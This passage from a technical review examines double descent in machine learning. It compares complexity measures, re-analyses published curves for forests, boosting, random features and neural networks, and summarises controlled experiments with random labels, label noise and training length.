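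With more inputs, the degrees of freedom exceeded the number of weights. A network with eight continuous inputs and 21 weights had 36 degrees of freedom, and one with 101 weights had 178, close to the number of examples. A hidden unit can shift its position to suit a particular label, so a weight can probably add more flexibility than a coefficient on a fixed input. Raising the weight decay to 0.1 lowered the 101-weight network's degrees of freedom from 178 to 116. Networks with 21 weights had 3.7, 22 or 36 degrees of freedom, depending only on their inputs and how the weights were arranged.

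The estimates also depend on the labels. They were generally higher when Zhou and Landsittel generated labels from a network of the same form than when they used coin tosses. All of these estimates are for the training inputs, so they would level off at n for interpolating networks. A version that flips one label at a time took two million training runs for a single simulated setting, which rules it out for large networks.

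### What each measure needs

The table lists the inputs to each measure. Only the emergent version of random-X degrees of freedom requires labels from outside the training set.

| Measure | What the calculation needs | Reflects architecture? | Reflects training? | Reflects inputs? | Reflects labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | The architecture | Yes | No | No | No |
| Degrees of freedom | Weights on the training labels, or repeated retraining with altered labels | Yes | Yes | Training inputs | Only if the fit is not a linear smoother |
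| Effective parameters at new inputs | Weights on the training labels at new inputs | Yes | Yes | Training and new inputs | Training labels, for trees and boosting |
| Random-X, intrinsic | Training and testing on pure noise | Yes | Yes | Training and new inputs | No |
| Random-X, emergent | Training error, estimated test error and noise variance | Yes | Yes | Training and new inputs | Training and held-out labels |
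| Feature-similarity complexity | Feature vectors, or gradients throughout training | Yes | Only if the features change | A sample of inputs | Only if the features change |
| Curvature-based effective dimension | Curvature of the training loss and the weight decay | Yes | Yes | Training inputs | In neural networks, but not in linear regression |

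## Published double-descent curves plotted again

Curth and colleagues and Allerbo and Schön tried their measures on the same published curves, from *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* by Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), the paper that gave double descent its name. Both groups reproduced the double-descent shape, but they disagreed about what belongs on the horizontal axis.

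### What grew along the axis

Each random Fourier feature is a wave function of an image's pixels, with a random direction and frequency. The model predicts with a weighted sum of these features, so it is a linear regression. Belkin and colleagues trained it on 10,000 MNIST digits with increasing numbers of features, using the minimum-norm solution once there were more features than digits. Test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the model could not classify digits. With many more features, the error fell below its lowest value before the peak.

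Their explanation is that a larger set of features contains smoother functions that fit the data exactly. They illustrated this by fitting ten points on a line with random ReLU features. The weights had a scaled length of about 695 with 40 features and about 159 with 4,000, and the curve with 4,000 features looked smoother.

The neural network experiment used networks with one hidden layer of increasing width, trained on 4,000 digit images. Test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units. That is ten parameters per image, because the network has ten outputs and must fit ten numbers for each image. The training procedure also changed at this threshold. Below it, each network started from the trained weights of a smaller one, the step size shrank during training, and training stopped once the network classified every training image correctly. Above it, networks started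 from random weights and trained for 6,000 passes through the data with a fixed step size.

A decision tree splits the inputs into regions, called leaves, and predicts the average training label in each. Belkin and colleagues raised the maximum number of leaves in a single tree until it fitted all 10,000 digits. A tree can't have more leaves than examples, so they then fixed the leaf limit and averaged the predictions of an increasing number of trees. They described the resulting axis, which combines leaves and trees, as a hybrid. The trees differ because each split considers a random subset of the pixels. Random forests usually also train each tree on a random resample of the data, but they left this out of the main experiment so that a single tree could interpolate.

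The boosting experiment also combined two quantities, the number of boosting rounds and the number of models averaged. Belkin and colleagues used trees with at most ten leaves, added rounds until the training error was close to zero, and then averaged several boosted models built independently. They used a high learning rate of 0.85 to reach interpolation quickly, and the double descent was less apparent at 0.1.

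### Separating leaves from trees

Curth and colleagues repeated the tree, boosting and random-feature experiments, again with 10,000 MNIST images, and varied one quantity at a time. With the number of trees fixed, test error either followed a U shape or fell and then levelled off (an L shape) as the number of leaves grew. With the number of leaves fixed, adding trees always produced an L shape. Boosting showed the same pattern, with rounds in place of leaves and averaged models in place of trees.

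The double-descent curve appears when a researcher follows the first of these curves to its end, adding leaves to a single tree, and then follows the second, adding trees. When Curth and colleagues switched earlier, while the single tree still had few leaves, the peak moved to a smaller parameter count or disappeared. Its position therefore depended on when they switched. Comesaña Cimadevila (2025), in *Evaluating Double Descent in Machine Learning*, got the same result on a genomic prediction task and a synthetic benchmark, where double descent appeared only when both the number of leaves and the number of trees grew.

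Goulet Coulombe (2020), in *To Bag is to Prune*, had already called double descent in forests an artefact, because extra trees average predictions instead of fitting the data more closely. An idealised forest shows how this works. Suppose ten training examples fall in a region where the true value is constant, so their labels differ only by noise of variance σ². A fully grown tree puts each example in its own leaf, and at a new input it returns one of the ten labels. If each tree picks its label at random, the average of B trees has an excess error of

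σ²·(1/10 + 0.9/B)

This is σ² for one tree, 0.28σ² for five and 0.145σ² for twenty. With very many trees, the forest predicts the mean of the ten labels, which is the best available prediction and the one a single tree would make if it stopped splitting at the right point. Goulet Coulombe concludes that a forest of overfitted trees prunes itself on new data, while still fitting its training data far too closely.

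### How complex is a forest?

Buschjäger and Morik (2021), in *There is no Double-Descent in Random Forests*, argue that a forest's error should be plotted against the average number of nodes per tree rather than the total, because learning theory bounds the error of an averaged model using the average complexity of its members. They trained forests of 256 trees on five data sets of about 15,000 to 45,000 examples, and raised the maximum number of leaves per tree from 2 to 16,384. The forests' test error fell steadily on four data sets, and the forests overfit slightly on the fifth. Single trees followed the usual U-shaped error curve on four of the five.

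Unlike Belkin and colleagues' experiment, this one never changes the number of trees. It shows that a forest of fixed size has no peak, which agrees with Curth and colleagues' decomposition. This result does not contradict the peak that appears as the number of trees grows from one to many.

Buschjäger and Morik also found that complexity did not explain why forests predict well. They estimated Rademacher complexity from the number of nodes and features, and the estimate was higher for forests than for single trees on four of the five data sets. They then used an overfitted tree to label noisy copies of the training data. A forest trained on those labels still didn't overfit. A single tree trained on labels from a good forest did overfit, although its estimated complexity was lower. They concluded that the training algorithm matters more than the class of models.

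The measure plotted on the vertical axis also matters. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, followed the original path for forests, adding leaves and then trees, but measured cross-entropy, which is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gives to the correct class. Cross-entropy peaked near the interpolation threshold with real training labels, and the peak was larger with random labels.

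The peak is so high on random labels because a tree with one leaf per example gives probability 1 to a single class, and that class is right only about one time in ten. Cheng and Spiegel replaced probabilities of zero with 10⁻¹², so each wrong answer has a cross-entropy of 27.6. With about 90% of answers wrong, the expected cross-entropy is about 24.9. A model that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1 scores 2.3, and averaging more trees moves the forest towards that score because the trees disagree. The classification error is about 90% throughout, so a graph of it would show no peak. Cheng and Spiegel also tested a Bayesian ensemble, which averages over many sets of trees sampled according to how well they fit the data and a prior. Its cross-entropy stayed near 2.3 on random labels.

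### Minimum-norm fitting as dimensionality reduction

In the random-feature experiment, only the number of features grows, but Curth and colleagues found a less obvious change of axis in the minimum-norm solution. They proved that, when features outnumber the n training examples, this solution makes the same predictions as a two-step procedure. The first step finds the n perpendicular directions in feature space that the training inputs span, without using the labels. The second runs ordinary least squares with one coefficient for each direction.

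A single training example shows this. Suppose its two features are 3 and 4 and its label is 10. The minimum-norm coefficients are 1.2 and 1.6. The training input has length 5 and points in the direction (0.6, 0.8). An input's position along that direction is 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, so the training example's position is 5. Least squares on this position alone gives a coefficient of 10/5 = 2, so the prediction is 2 × (0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂) = 1.2x₁ + 1.6x₂, the same as the minimum-norm fit. Adding a third feature with the value 12 changes the direction to (3, 4, 12)/13, but the label still determines only one coefficient, now 10/13.

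Adding features therefore has two different effects. Up to n features, each new one adds a coefficient that the labels determine. Beyond n, there are still only n such coefficients, and each extra feature only changes the directions they apply to. Curth and colleagues separated the two effects with principal component regression, which keeps only the k directions along which the training inputs vary most. Test error followed a U-shaped curve when they increased k with the number of extra features fixed, and an L-shaped curve when they added extra features with k fixed.

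The peak moves with k because the weakest directions have the smallest singular values and so contribute most of the fitted noise. In the Gaussian example with 100 examples, 100 inputs, a noise variance of 1 and a signal of 4, large-sample approximations give these excess errors:

| Directions kept (k) | Signal missed | Noise fitted | Excess test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
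| 70 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 90 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 0 | Infinite on average | Infinite on average |

All five models use the same 100 inputs and 100 examples. Adding features has a similar effect to dropping directions, because it raises the smallest singular values. Curth and colleagues confirmed that the directions became better conditioned as they added features.

Curth and colleagues then switched from adding directions to adding extra features at various values of k. The peak moved to a smaller number of features, and it vanished when they switched early enough. By switching back and forth, they produced several peaks, some at parameter counts above n. A second descent also appeared in models that never interpolated their training data. Chen and colleagues had already produced multiple peaks by choosing the order in which informative and uninformative features entered the model,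 whereas Curth and colleagues did so by adding the same features in a different way.

The argument that the peak is an artefact is weaker for regression than for trees. With trees, the experimenter decides when to stop adding leaves, but with minimum-norm regression the corresponding change happens at p = n whether or not anyone intends it. A researcher who adds features will see the peak there, as the revised parameter-count account predicts. To move it, Curth and colleagues had to change the fitting procedure by discarding directions, which is a form of regularisation. Their result shows that the peak depends on the procedure as well as on p and n, but not that the peak in ordinary minimum-norm regression is an artefact.

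### Folding the curves into a U

Curth and colleagues next replaced the parameter count with their measure of effective parameters at new inputs. They calculated it for telling zeros from the other nine digits, because a ten-class model is ten separate regressions, each with its own measure. For trees, boosting and random features, the measure rose up to the point where the axis changed and never rose after it. When they plotted test error against the measure, the models from the second descent folded back over the earlier ones, and the curves were U-shaped.

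The result is a family of U-shaped curves, one for each number of trees, boosted models or extra features. Increasing any of these lowered the error for any given number of leaves, rounds or directions. It also shifted the curve left, towards fewer effective parameters, and flattened its rising side. Large models were therefore less sensitive to the number of leaves, rounds or directions, which makes them easier to tune.

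### The 2026 re-analysis

Allerbo and Schön used smaller samples, with 10,000 training examples for the forests and 1,000 for every other model. They plotted the results against feature-similarity complexity, which measures how close to perpendicular a model's feature vectors are for different inputs.

For random Fourier features, this complexity rose with the number of features, so the second descent remained. The same happened for forests. Allerbo and Schön said adding leaves and then trees wasn't obviously the best way to control a forest's complexity, but their measure rose throughout. They proved that averaging B models raises the measure by an amount proportional to 1 − 1/B, so 20 trees give 95% of the largest possible rise from averaging. Resampling the data for each tree made no real difference.

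Neural networks and boosting gave the opposite result. Allerbo and Schön trained networks with one hidden layer, each starting from random weights, to tell cats from dogs in small grey CIFAR images. Test error showed double descent as the number of hidden units grew. But past a certain size, larger networks were less complex by Allerbo and Schön's measure, and the second descent disappeared when they plotted error against that measure. For boosting, they increased tree depth, whereas Belkin and colleagues had increased the number of rounds and then averaged models. The second descent in tree depth disappeared in the same way. Allerbo and Schön suggest that a high-capacity model adapts to the data more easily and so doesn't need to become more complex than necessary.

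For the networks trained on MNIST, Allerbo and Schön kept the original scheme, in which small networks start from trained weights and large ones from random weights. The second descent began exactly where the scheme switched to random weights, and the randomly started networks were less complex by Allerbo and Schön's measure. They concluded that double descent in this case may well be an artefact of the change in initialisation.

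In their experiment, the initialisation changed at the parameter count where the networks first became able to interpolate, so either the new initialisation or the ability to interpolate could have caused the descent. The direct test is to start every network from random weights, which Belkin and colleagues had done on MNIST in an appendix. The results varied much more from run to run, but the double descent was still clearly visible. Allerbo and Schön's own CIFAR networks also showed it with random weights throughout. Initialisation may therefore have sharpened the MNIST curve, but it is unlikely to be the only cause of the descent. The step size and stopping rule in the original experiment also changed at the threshold, and apparently did so in the appendix run too.

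### Why the two re-analyses disagree

A new horizontal axis moves the points of a graph sideways and leaves their heights alone. If the new measure rises whenever the old one does, the points stay in the same order and every peak remains. If the new measure rises and then falls, the curve doubles back on itself. The two re-analyses therefore disagree about which measures fall, and agree about the test errors:

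| Model | What grows before the peak | What grows after the peak | Effective parameters after the peak | Feature-similarity complexity after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Fourier features | Features, each adding a fitted coefficient | Features that only change the directions | Fall | Rises |
| Forest | Leaves in one tree | Trees | Fall | Rises |
| Boosting | Rounds | Boosted models averaged together | Fall | Not measured on this axis; falls with greater tree depth |
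| Network with one hidden layer | Hidden units | Hidden units | Not measured | Falls |

The measures move in opposite directions because Curth and colleagues' measure describes the fitted function, while Allerbo and Schön's describes the features, which determine the range of functions the model could fit. Adding trees or random features widens that range but makes the fitted function smoother.

In networks and boosted trees, Allerbo and Schön's measure also depends on training, so it can fall as these models grow. Their network result may therefore depend more on their averaging rule and small samples of images than their forest result does.

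How far the claim that double descent is an artefact holds depends on the model. For forests and boosting, as in the original experiments, it is largely right about the peak, which exists because the experimenters stopped increasing one quantity and started increasing another. Averaging does improve test error, but explaining that improvement doesn't require a new theory of overfitting. For random features, the claim is right only if complexity means the complexity of the fitted function. If it means the range of functions available to the model, test error does fall a second time as complexity grows. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues more modestly that double descent occurs when researchers track complexity by parameter count, which may be a poor measure for nonlinear models.

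The question is open for neural networks. Curth and colleagues deliberately left them out, but suggested looking for hidden complexity axes there too. Allerbo and Schön's results point to something similar, since larger networks became simpler by their measure, but those results come from two small image tasks.

### What re-plotting can and can't show

Re-plotting can refute a claim that one quantity determines test error. Curth and colleagues moved the peak by adding the same number of parameters in a different order, which would have been impossible if p and n alone determined where it falls. This is stronger evidence than the folded curves because it comes from newly trained models. It counts against the revised parameter-count account as a general law, though that account is still right for ordinary minimum-norm regression.

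A folded curve is much weaker evidence that the new measure is the cause, because any quantity that rises up to the threshold and then falls will produce one. Even n − |p − n|, which depends only on the parameter count p and the sample size n, folds the curve. With n = 100, it equals 50 at both p = 50 and p = 150.

More sensible measures have the same problem, because several of them rise and fall together. In Belkin and colleagues' random-feature experiments, the length of the coefficient vector also peaked at the threshold and then shrank. Allerbo and Schön found in simulations that the squared length of the coefficient vector behaved much like Curth and colleagues' measure. A graph against coefficient length could therefore fold as well, and we can't tell from the folding alone whether the second descent comes from smaller coefficients, more averaging or better directions.

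Separating these explanations requires changing one quantity while holding the others fixed, and predicting the effect on test error before measuring it. Forests partly allow this, because a researcher can set the number of leaves per tree and the number of trees independently. In a network with one hidden layer, each new unit adds parameters but also changes the available features and the course of training, so re-plotting a curve against width can't separate these effects.

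## Controlled experiments on neural networks

To separate the effect of network size from other influences, researchers have fixed the network and the number of examples and changed only the labels, the optimiser or the length of training. If the ratio of parameters to examples determines overfitting, these changes should not affect whether a network generalises or where its test error peaks.

### Real labels and random labels

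Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained the same networks twice on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10. In one run the photographs had their true labels. In the other, each had a label drawn at random from the ten classes, so there was nothing to learn. The architecture, the optimiser and its settings stayed the same. These are the results without weight decay or data augmentation (training on randomly shifted or mirrored versions of each image):

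| Network | Parameters | Parameters per example | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 33 | 85.8% | 100% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 28 | 76.1% | 99.8% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 35 | 52.4% | 100% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 24 | 50.5% | 99.3% |

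All four networks also fitted at least 99.8% of the true labels. After training on random labels, their test accuracy was about 10%, no better than guessing. A larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs with random labels from 1,000 classes. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting real ones. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels. The networks were therefore using the remaining pattern in the data while memorising the wrong labels.

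Capacity bounds give no useful guarantee for a class that can fit random labels, so class-level capacity can't explain these results. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if the networks belonged to a simple class, the gap between training and test error would be small for any labels. Random labels force a high test error, so the training error would also have to be high, but it was almost zero.

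Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n different inputs of d numbers each. The network uses d weights to reduce each input to a single number, which puts the examples in order. Each of the n hidden units has a threshold just below a different example and outputs zero for all earlier ones, so its output weight can be set to fit its own example without changing the network's output on the earlier ones. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, d is 2,352 and 102,352 weights are enough. Counting parameters therefore gives a reasonable idea of when a network of this kind could memorise its training set, although the proof does not show that ordinary training would find these weights.

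Parameter count is a poor predictor of test accuracy in this comparison. The small Inception network and the network with three hidden layers have nearly the same number of parameters and the same training set, but their test accuracies are 86% and 52%, respectively.

The experiment is also a problem for the flexibility account. If flexibility means a model's ability to fit any labels it is given, all four networks were about as flexible as a model can be on 50,000 examples, far more so than a regular pattern requires, yet some predicted well. The account holds only if flexibility is measured from the function that training finds on the actual labels, or if the account also considers how well the kinds of function the network tends to learn suit the data. Convolutional networks have built-in assumptions about images, which may explain why they did so much better here.

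Explicit regularisation did not explain the networks' generalisation either. Switching off weight decay and data augmentation lowered the small Inception network's test accuracy by about three percentage points. On ImageNet, switching off both of these and dropout (randomly silencing units during training) lowered accuracy from 77.8% to 59.8%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. With weight decay, however, AlexNet failed to fit the random labels at all, so in that case the penalty did limit what the network could memorise.

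### The same behaviour in a Gaussian process

In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020), Wilson and Izmailov repeated the random-label test with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose kernel sets how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. With a Gaussian kernel, it favours smooth functions but gives some probability to very rough ones. On CIFAR-10, it fitted every random label and had 10.4% accuracy on the test set. With the true labels, its accuracy was 72.8% on the training set and 54.3% on the test set.

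This result differs from the neural network one because the networks interpolated both sets of labels and the Gaussian process interpolated only the random set. Zhang and colleagues had already fitted a Gaussian kernel exactly to the true labels, with no penalty, and got a test error of 46%, almost the same accuracy as the Gaussian process. Wilson later showed that a Gaussian process could fit CIFAR-10 without training error as more and more labels were altered, while its test accuracy declined gradually. A model much older than deep learning can therefore memorise noise and still predict well.

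A kernel method on raw pixels classifies images much less accurately than a convolutional network. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed the images with an untrained convolutional network with 32,000 random filters, the kernel method's error fell from 46% to 17%. Better features reduced the error, although both versions could fit any labels.

Marginal likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the training labels before it is fitted to them, differs between real and random labels, unlike VC dimension and Rademacher complexity. Wilson and Izmailov found that it fell as they corrupted more labels, for both a Gaussian process and a neural network. The length of the coefficient vector is a less reliable measure. When Zhang and colleagues applied a minimum-norm kernel fit to MNIST digits, a preprocessing step that cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6% raised the length from about 220 to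 390.

### Effective model complexity

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, proposed a measure of flexibility for the whole training procedure, which includes the architecture, the optimiser and the number of training steps. Let T be the procedure and S a training set of n examples drawn from the data source. The effective model complexity is

EMC(T) = max { n : E[training error of T(S) on S] ≤ ε }

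where E averages over training sets of size n. In words, it is the largest number of examples that the procedure can fit almost perfectly. Nakkiran and colleagues set the tolerance ε at 0.1.

A researcher could measure the EMC directly by training on larger and larger samples. Suppose the average training error is 1% with 10,000 examples, 6% with 20,000, 9% with 30,000 and 20% with 40,000. The EMC is then between 30,000 and 40,000 at ε = 0.1, but between 10,000 and 20,000 at ε = 0.05.

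Unlike Rademacher complexity, the measure depends on how noisy and irregular the labels are, because they come from the data source. It uses no test labels, so it avoids the circularity of some extensions of effective parameters.

Their conjecture about natural data and neural networks has three parts:

- If EMC is sufficiently smaller than n, any change to the procedure that raises it lowers the test error.
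- If EMC is sufficiently larger than n, any change that raises it also lowers the test error.
- If EMC is close to n, a change that raises it may lower or raise the test error.

On this view, extra flexibility does harm only in a critical interval around the interpolation threshold. Counting parameters is a special case of measuring effective model complexity (EMC), because in regression on random Fourier features the EMC equals the number of features. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the test error of such models on Fashion-MNIST peaked where the number of features equalled the number of examples, as the revised parameter-count account predicts.

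### What moves the peak

In deep networks the peak moved. Nakkiran and colleagues varied the width of two kinds of image network, a five-layer convolutional network and ResNet18, an 18-layer network with shortcut connections between layers. They trained them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with between 0% and 20% of the training labels replaced by wrong ones. With 15% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, the test error of ResNet18 fell, rose to a peak where the networks could just fit the training set, and then fell again up to the standard width. These changes moved the peak:

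| Change | Effect on EMC | Effect on the peak |
|---|---|---|
| More wrong labels | Lowers it, because wrong labels are harder to fit | Moves to larger networks and grows |
| Data augmentation | Lowers it, because the network has to fit many versions of each image | Moves to larger networks |
| Longer training | Raises it | Moves to smaller networks |
| More training examples | None, but n is larger | Moves to larger networks |

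The first three changes leave n at 50,000, so none of them could move the peak if it always occurred at p = n or at any other fixed ratio of p to n. The revised parameter-count account also predicts the result in the last row, that a larger sample needs a larger model to interpolate it. The flexibility account predicted all four results, but only in general terms, and it does not give the width at which the peak will appear.

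The optimiser mattered too. On CIFAR-10 with clean labels and no augmentation, the five-layer network showed a peak when trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, but not with plain stochastic gradient descent. The Adam runs lasted 4,000 passes through the data, or about 1.6 million steps, while the gradient descent runs lasted 500,000 steps, so some of the difference may come from training length. OpenAI, where one of the researchers worked, also lists the optimiser among the changes that shift the threshold and the peak together.

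Adding wrong labels makes the peak in test error much easier to see. Without them, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 produced a plateau instead of a peak, though the peak did appear without added noise on CIFAR-100 and in translation. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that label noise is a proxy for anything that is hard for the model to express. If a fixed but very complicated rule had altered the labels, a perfect predictor could undo it, but the network would have the same difficulty as with random errors.

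*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) supports this with noise-free arithmetic problems, in which networks learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. Double descent was more likely with less training data. With the number of training examples fixed at 3,000, it was more pronounced when the network had to learn a harder pattern, which required squaring the sum before taking the remainder.

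Later work has reproduced the peak in test error as model size grows, mainly under noisy or difficult conditions. Wilson and Izmailov found it in ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, and found a stronger peak after reshuffling 20% of the labels. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) varied the width of a network with one hidden layer from 2 to 10,000 units on MNIST, with several training set sizes and no explicit regularisation. It found only the part of the curve beyond the threshold, where error falls with width. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes double descent in deep networks as well documented but still lacking a complete theory.

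### Longer training and more data

Nakkiran and colleagues also fixed the network and the sample and varied only the training time. With 20% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, the test error of large ResNets fell, rose as they began to fit the whole training set, and fell again. Networks of intermediate size, which could only just fit the data by the end of training, had a U-shaped error curve, so stopping early was best for them. The test error of small networks kept falling. In some cases the final error of a large network was lower than its first minimum.

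Of the two accounts, only the flexibility account allows test error to fall a second time during training. But in the results that Nakkiran and colleagues list, this second descent never occurred with clean labels, even on CIFAR-100 and in translation, where test error did peak at an intermediate model size.

To test the effect of sample size, Nakkiran and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to translate German into English. They trained networks of various sizes on 4,000 sentences and on 18,000, without adding label noise. The larger sample usually gave better predictions, but the peak in error on new text came at a larger network size. As a result, some networks of intermediate size predicted new text worse when trained on 18,000 sentences than on 4,000. The effect was weaker in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, where four times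 as much data brought no improvement for a range of widths.

This result doesn't favour either account. Linear regression with 100 parameters also gets worse as the sample grows from 50 towards 100, and counting parameters correctly predicts this. More data helped as usual for networks far from the threshold, whether small or large.

### Early stopping, penalties and averaging

Stopping each network at the point where its test error is lowest removes most of the double descent. Nakkiran and colleagues expected this, because a training procedure that stops before fitting the training set has an effective model complexity (EMC) below the sample size n. In machine translation, more data always helped under this stopping rule. But ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100 with clean labels still showed a peak in test error as model size grew, even with the best possible stopping. Nakkiran and colleagues'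 conjecture does not explain this peak, which they leave as an open question.

Weight decay did not always remove the peak. Five-layer networks trained on noisy CIFAR-10 labels with a decay of 0.0005 still showed double descent in both model size and training time. When Nakkiran and colleagues fixed the size of a ResNet18 and varied the decay from 0 to 0.1, test error again showed double descent, so varying the decay acted much like varying the width. They called this result preliminary, and some of the runs were unstable. Removing most of the peak takes a decay tuned to each network's size, as in their later work on optimal penalties.

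Averaging the predictions of several networks improved accuracy without any change to the size of the networks or the sample. When five ResNets voted on each image, accuracy improved most near the interpolation threshold. Wilson and Izmailov found double descent when they trained ResNet18 networks of different widths in the ordinary way. Averaging the predictions of many weight settings around one trained solution reduced it, and averaging over several independently trained solutions removed it, even with 20% of the labels reshuffled. This fits the explanation from linear regression. Near the threshold, networks that fit the same data differ widely in their other predictions, and averaging cancels much of the difference.

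### Objections to effective model complexity

Measuring EMC takes a lot of computation, because each value requires many training runs on samples of different sizes. If a network already fits all of its training examples, its EMC is at least n, and finding the exact value requires more labelled examples than the researcher has. The interpolation threshold is easier to find, because the researcher only needs to see where the training error reaches zero.

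A more serious problem is that the conjecture doesn't define the width of the critical interval. Nakkiran and colleagues chose ε = 0.1 by rule of thumb, had no formal definition of "sufficiently smaller" or "sufficiently larger", and did not fully understand what sets the interval's width. The conjecture is therefore hard to refute, because if a network gets worse as its EMC rises, anyone can say that it was still inside the interval.

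EMC is also a poor way to rank networks that already interpolate. Read literally, the conjecture implies that a higher EMC always means a lower test error beyond the interval. Data augmentation lowers EMC, so removing it should lower such a network's test error. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, removing it from the small Inception network reduced test accuracy from 89.3% to 85.8%, although training accuracy was 100% in both cases. This result is consistent with the conjecture only if the network, which could memorise 50,000 random labels, was still too close to the threshold. A simpler explanation is that augmentation gives the network correct information about photographs, which a count of fitted examples does not reflect.

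*Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) by Maddox, Benton and Wilson uses effective dimension, a measure based on the curvature of the training loss. Among networks with almost zero training loss, it tracked test performance closely, even though they calculated it from the training data alone. Wilson reports that for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, effective dimension rose with width up to the interpolation regime, then fell along with the test loss. He also notes as a weakness that rewriting a network's weights in a different form can change the curvature without changing any prediction.

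### Effective parameters of a network

Curth and colleagues' measure of effective parameters applies only to models whose predictions are weighted sums of the training labels, and a neural network's predictions are not obviously of that form. In *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) showed how to write them that way by approximating the effect of each training step as linear in the change to the weights. With squared error, each step then changes a prediction by a weighted sum of the current errors on the training examples. Each error is a label minus a prediction, and that prediction is already a weighted sum of labels plus a term for the network's initial output, so the updated prediction has the same form.

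Suppose a network starts by predicting zero everywhere and trains on one example with label y. Each step closes half of the remaining error at that example and moves the prediction at a new input by 0.3 times the same error. The predictions at the training input and the new input are 0.5y and 0.3y after one step, and 0.75y and 0.45y after two. They converge to y and 0.6y, so the label has a weight of 1 at the training input and 0.6 at the new input. The number of effective parameters at each input is the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 at the training input and 0.36 at the new input.

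In a real network these factors change during training, so Jeffares and colleagues recalculate them at every step. They tested the approximation on a network trained to distinguish threes from fives among 1,000 MNIST digits. With small learning rates, the approximate and actual predictions were almost identical, and the error was orders of magnitude smaller than when they treated the whole of training as one linear step.

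They then trained networks with one hidden layer to tell cats from dogs, the task on which Allerbo and Schön later found that larger networks had less complex features. The number of effective parameters rose steadily with width when measured at the training inputs, but at test inputs it fell once the network was past the interpolation threshold. Effective parameters at test inputs and feature complexity are quite different measures, but both indicate that wider networks become simpler on this task. Neither measure uses test labels, although both studies share the weakness of all re-plotted curves.

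Jeffares and colleagues also tracked the measure during grokking, in which a network's test performance improves long after it has fitted the training set. Earlier researchers had traced grokking to weights that shrink late in training, but grokking also occurs in a polynomial regression task where the weights grow. In both cases, the effective parameters at training and test inputs moved apart as the test error improved. On MNIST, the delay came from unusually large starting weights. With normal starting weights and the same parameter count and sample size, the network generalised after about 100 steps instead of 100,000 and used far fewer effective parameters.

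The method requires the gradient for every training and test example at every step, which is likely to take too much computation for very large networks. As with trees, the weights on the labels depend on the labels themselves, so the measure is not exactly the variance of the predictions and could, in principle, differ between real and random labels.

### Memorising examples or learning features

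In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues at Anthropic studied a network small enough that they could see what it had stored. Each input was a list of 10,000 numbers, called features, each with a 0.1% chance of being active, so a typical input had about ten active features. The network was trained to compress each input to a few numbers, two in the main experiment, and reconstruct the original from them.

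With a small training set, the network memorised the training examples and placed them at the corners of a regular polygon in the two-dimensional space. The weights for individual features showed no clear structure. With 5,000 examples or more, the network placed five of the features at the corners of a pentagon and mostly ignored the rest. In between, the arrangement was messy and the test loss rose to a peak. The targets were identical to the inputs, so there was no label noise. The error came from compressing 10,000 features into two numbers.

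The network had 30,000 parameters at every sample size. Under the revised parameter-count account, the peak would occur at 30,000 examples, or at three if each of the 10,000 numbers in an example's output counts as a separate label. The transition took place between roughly 700 and 5,000 examples.

Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, tested two explanations for where the network switches from storing examples to storing features. If weight decay sets this point by limiting how many examples the network can store, stronger decay should make the switch happen earlier, but it had no effect. In networks with two hidden dimensions, the switch depended instead on how often each feature appeared in the training set, and happened once each had appeared about ten times. The pattern was less clean in networks with more hidden dimensions.

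Jermyn also repeated the main experiment and found the same three regimes. However, his networks began to learn general features at 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and their test loss in the middle range reached 5,000, compared with about 1 in the original. Neither he nor Henighan and colleagues could explain the differences. Marius Hobbhahn found double descent again with fewer and less sparse features and with other loss functions. The bump seems robust, though its size and exact position vary between experiments.

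### Clean and noisy labels in a long training run

Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-Wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, gave 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label and trained fully connected networks with three, five and seven layers. They tracked the correctly and wrongly labelled images separately. The seven-layer network learned the correctly labelled images in the first 100 passes through the data. From then until about pass 7,000, it learned the wrong labels and its test loss rose. The test loss then fell, although the network continued to fit the wrong labels.

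The other two networks showed no second descent, even after a million passes. The three-layer network's test loss rose and stayed up, while the five-layer network's did not rise. By the end, all three fitted the clean and noisy labels about equally well. They have roughly 3.7, 9.2 and 14.4 million weights, so each has far more than one parameter per example, and more than one for each of the ten outputs per example. Neither the ability to fit the training set nor passing some threshold of parameters per example explains why only one network had a second descent. Size may still matter, since that network was the largest.

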